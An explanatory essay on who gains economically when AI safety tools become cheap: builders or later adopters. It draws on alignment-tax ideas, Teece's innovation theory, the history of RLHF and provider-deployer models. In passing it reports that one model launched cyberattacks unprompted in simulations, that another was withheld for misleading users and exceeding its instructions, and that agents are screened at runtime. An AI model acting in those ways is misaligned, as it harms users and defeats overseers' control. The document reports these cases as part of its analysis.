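# Who gains when AI safety tools become cheap: the developers who build them or those who use them later

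## What safety tools cost and what it means to gain from them

AI safety tools are the methods, software, models and data that developers use to align, test, monitor or safeguard AI models. Some organisations (builders) pay to invent these tools. Other developers (later users) adopt them afterwards, often for free, because builders publish many of them. When a tool becomes cheap, the saving may stay with its builder or go to later users, or competition may turn it into something else, such as an earlier release date. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know the kind of tool, which of its costs has fallen, and what counts as a gain.

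Alignment training changes the model itself. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then uses the second model's scores to train the first one further. OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

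Evaluation measures the model without changing it. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched cyberattacks unprompted at significantly higher rates than its two predecessors, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

Runtime safeguards check requests, answers or actions while a model is in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, and it screens each agent's actions before they take effect. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

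Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. One simple interpretability tool is the activation probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes along the way to estimate whether, for example, a conversation is about making a weapon. An interpretability tool can also be a runtime safeguard, since a developer can run the same probe on live traffic.

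### What a tool costs, and what open release removes

Inventing a safety tool takes researchers, computing power and many failed experiments. A developer that adopts the tool then has to fit it to its own models and software and test that it works there. Each time the tool runs, it uses computing power and adds delay, and it wrongly blocks some harmless requests.

Developers disclose little about what safety tools cost to invent. Anthropic called its safety work resource-intensive in its September 2026 share prospectus but gave no total (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It has published that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so the figure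 is on the low side. Anthropic also cautions that safety research tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*). Neither disclosure shows what any single tool cost to develop.

The cost of using a safeguard depends on how many checks it runs. At a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per check, a billion checks a month would cost $100,000.

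Open release means publishing a tool's method, code, data or model weights so that others may use it. This removes the cost of invention for later users. It can also lower their cost of adoption, depending on what the builder publishes, because starting from working code takes less work than rebuilding the tool from a paper. The cost of use remains, since each developer still pays for the computing to run the tool on its own traffic. The builder has already paid to invent the tool and gets nothing back from the release itself.

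*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces the model's general ability only slightly. The paper's own method adds synthetic text to the data a developer would train its model on anyway, and needs no new algorithm or architecture.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of making a model safe the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided it into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT's release.

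A performance tax is a loss of ability. If an unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned version scores less, the gap is the tax. Leike proposes to express it in computing power: how much more must the aligned model use, when it answers, to get back to Z? If the developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the computing bill doubles and the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to generate four answers on a tenth of all tasks, that means three extra runs on a tenth of the tasks, or 30 per cent. (Leike puts this case at 40 per cent, which is right only if the four runs come on top of an ordinary first one.)

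The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Alignment training had made the product better, so developers would adopt it without persuasion. But refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost as the usefulness a model loses on harmless requests, compared with the same model before safety training.

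Development taxes cover researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. Leike guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT was roughly 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that cost would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A fixed cost like this is hardest on small developers if each has to pay it alone, so they have the most to gain when someone else has already paid it.

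The time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model's release. OpenAI's alignment pipeline for GPT-3, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations, took about nine months; by the time of the essay, the company could do it in three by reusing data and code. Those timings are old, but a delay still costs a developer whatever customers would have paid in the meantime. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed the model was too prone to mislead users and go beyond its instructions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding laziness when the task gets hard, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

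Leike himself points out that reuse has a limit. At some point developers can no longer align more capable models with the old techniques, and somebody has to pay to invent new ones.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the tax, which markovial and Dakara describe on the Alignment Forum. One is to pay it, meaning that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it by finding cheaper methods. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned model if there were no tax, but if the tax were so high that alignment destroyed all performance, developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and none. Cheap tools reduce the tax, and a smaller tax also takes less resolve to pay. How small it has to be depends on the market. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might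 be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor.

### Four kinds of gain

Most obviously, a developer can save money, either by not having to invent a tool or by running a cheaper one than before. It can also earn revenue by selling the tool or by selling more of a model that the tool has improved, as happened with InstructGPT.

A developer may also gain a stronger position with customers and regulators. This gain is hard to measure, even for a company that has built its reputation on safety. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but Wang and Soni report that it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear. The possible losses are easier to describe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that failure to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results.

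The remaining gain is lower risk, and most of it goes to people who neither build nor buy the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets its users make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer much of the harm, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. Developers also get some of the gain from lower risk. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including a rival's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. A developer with that worry has a selfish reason to want its competitors to use good safeguards, and perhaps to share its own with them.

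Economists call a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it a spillover. Safety research probably produces many spillovers, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because its results are mostly intangible, such as algorithms, and most of its costs come up front. A public benchmark, a standard test that anyone can use to compare models, is a nearly pure example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that one group's use of a benchmark does not prevent another's, and that regulators, researchers and corporate buyers all benefit from a test that a single organisation may have paid for.

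Appropriability is how much of the gain from an innovation the innovator can keep. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece argues that it depends mainly on the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. He gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of something easy to protect, and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best way to allocate resources, as an example of something almost impossible to protect. A safety method published with its code is much like the algorithm, while a safeguard that runs only on its builder's servers is closer to the syrup formula.

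### Five developers and one tool

In an invented example, a tool costs 12 units of money to build and saves each of five developers 4 units after running costs. One developer builds it and releases it for free. The other four each spend 1 unit adopting it.

| | Saves | Pays | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Each later user | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Four later users together | 16 | 4 | +12 |
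| All five developers | 20 | 16 | +4 |

The group comes out ahead, but the builder would have done better not to build the tool. A developer that counts only its own savings will pay up to 4 to build it. For the group, the tool is worth building at any price up to 16, which is the 20 saved less the 4 spent on adoption. Between 4 and 16, the group would gain from the tool, but no single developer has a reason to pay for it. Even below 4, developers are tempted to wait. At a price of 3, a developer ends up 1 ahead if it builds the tool and 3 ahead if it lets a rival build it.

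The builder could cover its shortfall by selling the tool to the four customers. It needs 8 in total, or 2 from each, and each would pay up to 3. At a fee of 2.5, the builder collects 10, which is 2 more than it needs, and each customer still gains 0.5. This works only if the builder can withhold the tool from those who do not pay, which it cannot do if the tool is released openly.

Reputation might also make up the builder's loss, without a fee. If the release brings in contracts worth 9, the builder finishes 1 ahead. But if it won those contracts from the other four developers, the group as a whole gains nothing from them.

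A subsidy of 9, paid by taxpayers, would also put the builder 1 ahead. The table doesn't include the public's lower risk. If safer models prevent 10 worth of harm to the public, the subsidy is worth its cost.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a related problem. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms and bargains with each of them over the fee. Extra safety training by the provider benefits all the firms, but the provider captures only part of that benefit. With flat subscription fees, its share is φ, its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the industry's joint profit, where ρ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training data carries over to the firms' tasks. When both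 are one half, the provider invests a quarter of that amount. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but the provider cannot raise that money by bargaining with each firm separately, and Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider might help. The model excludes catastrophic risk and assumes paying customers. The builder of a free tool has even less incentive to invest, since rivals who download it pay nothing.

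In the five-developer example, who gains depends on which cost falls. If the cost of building drops from 12 to 3, the whole saving goes to the builder, whose net gain rises from −8 to +1. If adoption becomes free, the later users' combined net gain rises from 12 to 16 and the builder stays at −8. If the tool becomes cheaper to run, so that it saves each developer 6 instead of 4, the builder rises to −6 and the later users to +20.

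These calculations all assume that developers keep what they save, and that the builder's only direct gain is the same 4 that everyone else gets. The three views of who gains differ over those assumptions. The first is that builders gain most, because they already have the customers, computing power and expert staff (what Teece calls complementary assets) to profit from a tool. The second is that later users gain most, because they get the tool without paying to invent it. The third is that neither group keeps the saving, because competition pushes developers to spend it on releasing more capable models sooner.

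## The case that builders gain most

Rivals can copy a published safety tool, but the copy may be worth less to them than the original is to its builder. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The builder uses the tool before anyone else.
2. It designs the tool around its own models, so the tool works best on them.
3. It employs the people who understand the tool, including whatever they never wrote down.
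4. It owns the customers and computing power that turn a better model into revenue.

In the example of five developers, the builder lost 8 units because the tool saved it only 4, the same as everyone else. The four premises are reasons to think the builder gets more than 4. To break even, it would need the tool to be worth 12, three times what each rival saves.

The premise about customers and computing power matters most, because the other advantages shrink as rivals learn. It comes from a general theory of innovation that Teece first published in 1986. He was writing about products such as medical scanners and personal computers, so using the theory to predict who profits from AI safety tools goes beyond its original subject.

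### Teece's framework and the CT scanner

Teece combines appropriability, dominant designs and complementary assets to explain why firms that invent important products so often lose the profits to others.

How much of an innovation's value its developers can capture, known as appropriability, depends partly on whether the know-how behind it is codified or tacit. Anyone can pass on codified knowledge, such as a safety tool's code, in a document, but tacit knowledge spreads only when someone who has it shows others. A sense of which training runs will fail, and why, is mostly tacit, which is the best support for the premise about staff.

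A dominant design is the version of a product that becomes standard in its market. Until one emerges, firms compete with very different designs. Afterwards they compete mainly on price. An inventor can lose by committing to a design too early. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service several years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and the 707 became the dominant design.

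Complementary assets are whatever else a firm needs to make money from an innovation. Some are generic, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, and a firm can buy or rent them. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, which were of little use without the engine. Such assets take time and money to build, so a firm that already has them can demand a large share of the profit. Teece thought that if an invention is easy to copy and established firms completely control the specialised assets, those firms could conceivably take all the profit.

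His main example is the CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, scanned a pig's brain in the late 1960s, and EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing for it than for their usual equipment, which EMI could not provide and was slow to recognize as important. Competitors could also take the machine apart and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for reliability and service. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, just before new federal controls on hospital spending shrank the market. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and EMI's failing scanner business drove the company into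 a takeover. EMI still collected royalties, but other companies made most of the money from the scanner.

The theory therefore predicts that whoever owns the complementary assets will gain. IBM made large profits from a personal computer with no especially advanced technology. A large AI developer that builds its own safety tools is in a better position than EMI, because it also has a model to improve with them and customers for that model. But a rival with equally good assets can gain as much from the same tool, and a research group with neither a model nor customers may earn most by selling itself to a company that has both.

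Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, is more pessimistic about inventors of what he calls enabling technologies, which keep improving and make further inventions easier. He counts AI among them. He writes that their pioneers can typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value". Where the software is open source, he expects firms with valuable complements to have the advantage. For deep learning, these complements are large amounts of good data and a distinctive product.

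### RLHF from 2017 to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best test of the argument because researchers developed it partly for alignment and it became part of a very successful product.

Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind together introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and published how it worked. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from their choices. The method needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and the researchers could teach an agent a complicated new behaviour with about an hour of human time. Human feedback had looked too expensive for this kind of training,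 so from the start RLHF was a case of a safety tool becoming cheap.

Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of different models. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

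The computing was also cheap. Training the largest model on demonstrations and then on feedback took about 65 petaflop/s-days, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations a second.) Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 per cent is higher because it also covers staff and payments for feedback. At either figure, a rival that already had a large model could afford to repeat the work from the published description.

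A rival could not get OpenAI's customers from the paper. Most of the training prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. To see whether public data would do as well, the team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. This supports the premise about customers, but less strongly than it might seem, because the comparison used prompts from OpenAI's own customers and the FLAN and T0 models had no training on human feedback. A version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations beat those two models only slightly, so the customer prompts alone probably explain a small part of the gap.

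The idea that a tool works best on its builder's models has less support. RLHF had worked on games, simulated robots and text summaries before OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, and little about it was specific to GPT-3. An activation probe fits this idea better, since a developer with a different model would have to train its own.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasts it with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had withdrawn two weeks before ChatGPT's launch after complaints that it made things up. Both chatbots used the same underlying technology, but only OpenAI had refined its bot with human feedback. That method had been public for five years by then, so publication alone had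 not ended OpenAI's head start.

People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano (2023), one of the method's inventors, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor trained without it, which suggested a real but modest improvement.

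A commenter on the essay disagreed and pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine a few months later. Sydney seemed to have had the next best kind of training, and the commenter called it "economically unviable". The commenter also quoted a Reuters report that the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch.

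Neither side could isolate the effect of RLHF. The Sydney argument relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and Christiano's comparison doesn't rule out the effects of other changes OpenAI made between the two models. If Christiano is right, OpenAI still gained a great deal, but mostly because it had a strong model and offered it in a free, convenient chat window. Those are complementary assets, so his account fits Teece's theory at least as well as his critic's.

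### How long the lead lasted

Tacit knowledge protects a company only while it can keep its staff, and some of the people who understood RLHF left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, two of its authors had also left, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for the Alignment Research Center.

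The method also became simpler. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three later techniques that, unlike RLHF, do not require a developer to learn a separate reward function. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for whether each answer is desirable, so people don't have to compare answers. A developer that used these techniques could skip part of the process that OpenAI had worked out at its own expense.

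By June 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In August, International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026) also reported that it was outpacing OpenAI on annualised revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by November, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Its revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million.

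So OpenAI's lead after ChatGPT lasted about three and a half years at most. OpenAI may regain it. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) describes growth slowing at Anthropic while it seems to be picking up at OpenAI.

These revenues measure the success of whole companies, and RLHF explains little of the difference between the two companies. Both had long had the method by 2026, so other factors decided which was ahead. Axios credits Anthropic's early focus on business customers, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits its early focus on coding.

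Anthropic's success also does not clearly support either side. The company was a later user of RLHF, but one of its founders had helped invent the technique. Most likely, some of the inventors did very well, while the organisation that had paid them could not keep the advantage to itself.

Much of the money goes to the owners of computing power. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it did not own one of the assets that, according to the argument, a builder owns. Anthropic is due to pay Google about $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs over the past three years far exceeded its revenue. It made its first operating profit only in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly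 strong*.

Anthropic buys from six partners, so none of these suppliers has the complete control that, in Teece's theory, would let it take all the profit. But Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so they gain both when it sells more and when it needs more computers. Google co-invented RLHF through DeepMind, but its income from Anthropic depends on its data centres and investments, which it would have had without the invention.

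### When safety work improves the product

If making a model safer also makes it more useful, the alignment tax is negative, and a builder can earn back the cost of a safety tool by selling a better product. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and wants more public funding for it, argues in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that such work can give developers a competitive edge. Its main example is RLHF, which it says the leading labs have to use to stay competitive, whether or not they care much about alignment.

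But if competition requires every lab to use a technique, it no longer gives any of them an advantage. Its builder can charge more only until rivals catch up, and after that customers get better models without paying extra. A negative tax speeds this up, because rivals would copy the technique for commercial reasons alone.

Several of AE Studio's other examples would be easy to share. Aligner is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, and its developers can attach it to many systems without changing them. Another technique trains a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones. It improved mathematical reasoning with about 50,000 examples and roughly an hour of training. A builder that publishes a method requiring so little data and training can expect a very short lead.

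AE Studio also quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that alignment training improved the abilities of large models. If the benefit is greatest for large models, it favours companies that can afford to train them, including those that did not help invent the method.

It is also unclear how much of InstructGPT's improvement was in safety. When the instructions asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT had become better at doing what users asked, which customers will pay for. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill, and the customer making the request won't pay for it. The training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, though the team removed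 most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training objective. The method's tax was therefore negative on one measure and positive on another.

### Reputation and the choice of test

A builder's reputation for safety is one of the better candidates for a lasting gain, because rivals can't acquire it by downloading the tool. General Electric and Technicare had an advantage of this kind over EMI. Anthropic also expects to gain from its reputation, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to sound as normal as possible. A company whose safety record was clearly winning it customers would have little reason to do that, although lawyers make most prospectuses cautious.

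Customers also have trouble judging how good a safeguard is, but can easily compare prices. Forlini cites a report that software engineers have been moving to OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts. If that is typical, a reputation for safety may help a builder win a contract but will not protect it from a cheaper rival for long.

A builder may also gain by setting the tests that others have to pass, which in Teece's terms would mean helping to decide the dominant design. OpenAI did something like this with InstructGPT. The model's scores had fallen on several public tests, but Ouyang and colleagues argued that these tests were a poor guide to what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. They judged the model mainly by what people preferred, and it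 won easily on that measure. They were probably right about the customers, and labellers who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had produced some. Still, the choice of test favoured OpenAI, which had trained its model on this kind of preference.

That advantage is hard to keep, because any developer can hire people to compare answers. If the builder publishes its test, rivals can train their models to do well on it, but if it keeps the test private, others are unlikely to adopt it as a standard.

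## The case that later users gain most

Inventors usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the benefit from new technology in the decades after the Second World War. If safety tools are like other inventions, most of a tool's value will probably go to people other than its builder, and developers who adopt it later are obvious candidates.

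### How little innovators keep

Nordhaus asked whether better technology mostly lowers prices or mostly raises profits, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). If innovators can keep most of the benefit, prices fall little and profits rise. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk.

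He estimates that an innovator keeps 7 per cent of the benefit in the first year. That share then shrinks by 20 per cent a year, as patents expire, rivals imitate the product and better ones replace it. Society goes on benefiting, so the innovator's share of the total is well below 7 per cent. In a simplified calculation that treats the benefit as permanent, the innovator's share of the total is a × r/(r + d), where a is the first-year share, d is the yearly rate at which it shrinks, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money counts for less. With a discount rate of 9 per cent, this gives 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or 2.2 per cent.

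Software may be even harder to profit from. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by close to $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that the rise would make sense if these companies could keep 90 per cent of the benefit from their innovations. By his estimates, they could expect only $400 billion. Imitators could enter the industry quickly, and information costs a lot to produce but very little to copy. Safety tools also cost very little to copy.

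An average over the whole economy may still be a poor guide, because the innovator's share varies widely between industries. Better methods of weather forecasting are public knowledge, so their inventors can keep almost none of the benefit, whereas a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of it. The share kept by the builder of a safety tool similarly depends on whether the builder publishes it. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the gains to society.

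The 2.2 per cent also comes on top of a normal return, so the average innovator gets its money back. A builder that gives its tool away may lose money, as in the example of five developers, where the builder spent 12 and got back 4.

A bigger problem for this argument is that, in Nordhaus's framework, most of the other 98 per cent reaches customers as lower prices. Rivals that copied the invention presumably had to cut their prices too. His estimate is therefore good evidence that builders won't keep the gain, but weak evidence that other developers will get it.

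The total gain is probably large. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7 per cent of GDP. But every later advance arrives a year late, so income is about 1.8 per cent lower in every future year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that permanent loss is worth 1.8/0.05, or 36 per cent of a year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives about $13 of benefit for every dollar of research.

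Jones and Summers put the benefit at about $5 on conservative assumptions. Research takes time to pay off, and companies often have to buy new equipment before they can use the results. With an average delay of 20 years, the return falls to $4.90. Other corrections raise the return, because GDP leaves out benefits such as longer lives. GDP would also miss much of the harm that a safety tool prevents.

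These figures are averages over successful and failed projects, and an additional dollar could return less than the average if the best ideas already have funding. Jones and Summers think the difference may be small, because people are bad at picking the best ideas in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores had almost no relation to how well each startup later did.

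### Which safety research spills over

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that the benefits of safety research tend to spill over to others because the research is mostly intangible and its costs come up front. Trout makes an exception for research that improves established methods such as RLHF, which companies have refined extensively, but expects too little spending on exploratory work, such as ways to control useful but untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability. In December 2025, Trout considered all three fields to be about five years old or younger.

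RLHF was exploratory research when its inventors published it in 2017. Once it was part of a successful product, companies that had not paid for the early work had a commercial reason to refine it. If this pattern is typical, later users gain most from research whose commercial value is still uncertain when the builder pays for it.

Trout's evidence of underinvestment is weaker than the reasoning. In a survey, 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. They may be right, but the survey can't show that spillovers cause the underinvestment. Trout also works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance as part of the remedy, although the company did not fund the research.

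Copying is only one reason for builders to invest too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Better legal protection against copying would not solve this, since neither builders nor later users could charge the people a tool protects.

Developers also have to share their research before later users can benefit from it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies can publish most interpretability research, which studies the inner mechanisms of models, without much risk. Some defences against deliberate attacks are safer to keep secret, because attackers could learn how to defeat them. Later users may therefore get a great deal of interpretability research for free but still have to develop some of their defences themselves.

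The same study mentions that the three leading AI companies all began partly as attempts to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Their leaders and staff may therefore do more safety research than is profitable. This helps later users, who can benefit from a tool even if building it was a bad investment.

### One provider and eight deployers

A builder may lose much of the gain even if it keeps its tool private and charges for it, as the provider does in Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its customers. The customers build products on the provider's AI model and do not train rival models, so the results apply to rival labs only indirectly.

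Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model assumes that the provider's reputation does not. The provider cares about safety only because it can charge more for a safer chatbot. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much extra safety training to give its model.
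2. It bargains with each agency over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

When the provider and an agency bargain, they take turns making offers and treat the deals with all other agencies as settled. If they fail to agree, the agency does without the chatbot. Otherwise they split the gain from the deal, and the provider gets a share φ. The provider has already paid for its safety training by then, so the agency has no reason to reimburse the cost. It pays only a share φ of what the training is worth to it.

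Each agency aims for the level of safety at which another batch of training data would cost as much as it saves in accidents. General data from the provider is less useful for travel questions than an agency's own data, so n batches from the provider are worth only n^ρ of the agency's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The agency supplies the rest of the data it needs to reach its target. So as long as the agencies still do some training of their own, more training by the provider saves them money but does not make the chatbots safer.

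With m agencies, each paying λ per batch it trains on, the provider saves them mλn^ρ in total by training on n batches. If each of the provider's batches costs λₚ, the industry's joint profit is highest when n is (mρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)). The provider receives only a fraction φ of the saving, so with flat subscription fees it stops at (φmρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)). This is φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the industry optimum, or a quarter when φ and ρ are both one half.

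Suppose there are eight agencies, every batch costs 1 unit, the model starts with no safety data, and each agency wants safety worth 6 of its own batches. The industry does best if the provider trains on 16 batches. These cost 16 and are worth √16 = 4 batches to each agency, so they save the agencies 32 in total. But the provider collects only half of the saving, so it trains on only 4 batches. These cost 4 and are worth 2 to each agency, so they save 16 in total, of which the provider collects 8. If it trained on 16 batches, it would collect 16 in fees for safety but also spend 16, leaving no profit.

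The agencies together gain 8 from the provider's training, and the provider gains 4. Tsoy's formulas imply that deployers in this situation gain more than the provider whenever φ is below 1/(2 − ρ), which is two thirds here.

Charging for each token (a short piece of text) instead of a flat subscription makes the provider invest even less. This raises the cost of serving each additional customer, so the agencies use the chatbot less and there is less profit to share. If the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical, the provider's investment drops from 25 to about 17 per cent of the industry optimum.

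The agencies themselves have the opposite problem. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With the same eight agencies, if doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 1.8 times as much safety as would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also reduces profits, which can give agencies less reason to invest. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can either raise or lower total safety.

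Industry profit leaves out harm to customers beyond what the agencies pay for, so it does not follow that the chatbots are too safe. When Tsoy includes that harm, the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of it.

The model also leaves out catastrophes. It covers only errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, that become steadily rarer as developers add training data. It assumes that all the deployers are alike and that AI does not drive any of them out of business.

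### Standards, subsidies and who pays

Rules and subsidies for the provider mainly change who pays for safety, because the agencies adjust their own training. The following table extends the example. The chatbots are equally safe in all three cases.

| | Provider's batches | Provider's gain | Eight deployers' gain | Taxpayers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
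| Provider must train on 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Taxpayers pay half the provider's costs | 16 | 8 | 16 | −8 | 16 |

A minimum standard for the provider benefits the deployers at the provider's expense, and if it is too strict, the provider may leave the market. A subsidy leaves both better off but costs taxpayers 8. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy by taxing the companies that gain from it.

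To make the chatbots safer, a policy has to change the safety level the agencies aim for. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot has no effect at or below 6, the level they already choose. A higher standard requires the agencies to do more, and the provider never responds by doing less. But an agency facing a very strict standard might decide not to use AI.

A subsidy to the agencies also works. If it halved their cost per batch, they would aim for about 8.5 batches instead of 6, again assuming that doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. Higher fines for accidents would also make the chatbots safer, but would reduce profits.

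Moving existing legal liability from the agencies to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Tsoy assumes throughout that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly.

The result that standards never reduce safety depends on how the companies share their revenue. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a deployer that agree on how to split revenue before either invests. Suppose they split it equally, each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, and raising safety by x costs a company x². Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

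Now suppose that a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.8, which is lower than the product's existing level. Because the deployer has to meet the standard, the provider can leave all the safety work to it. Safety falls to 0.8, the provider's profit rises to 0.8, and the deployer's profit drops to 0.16.

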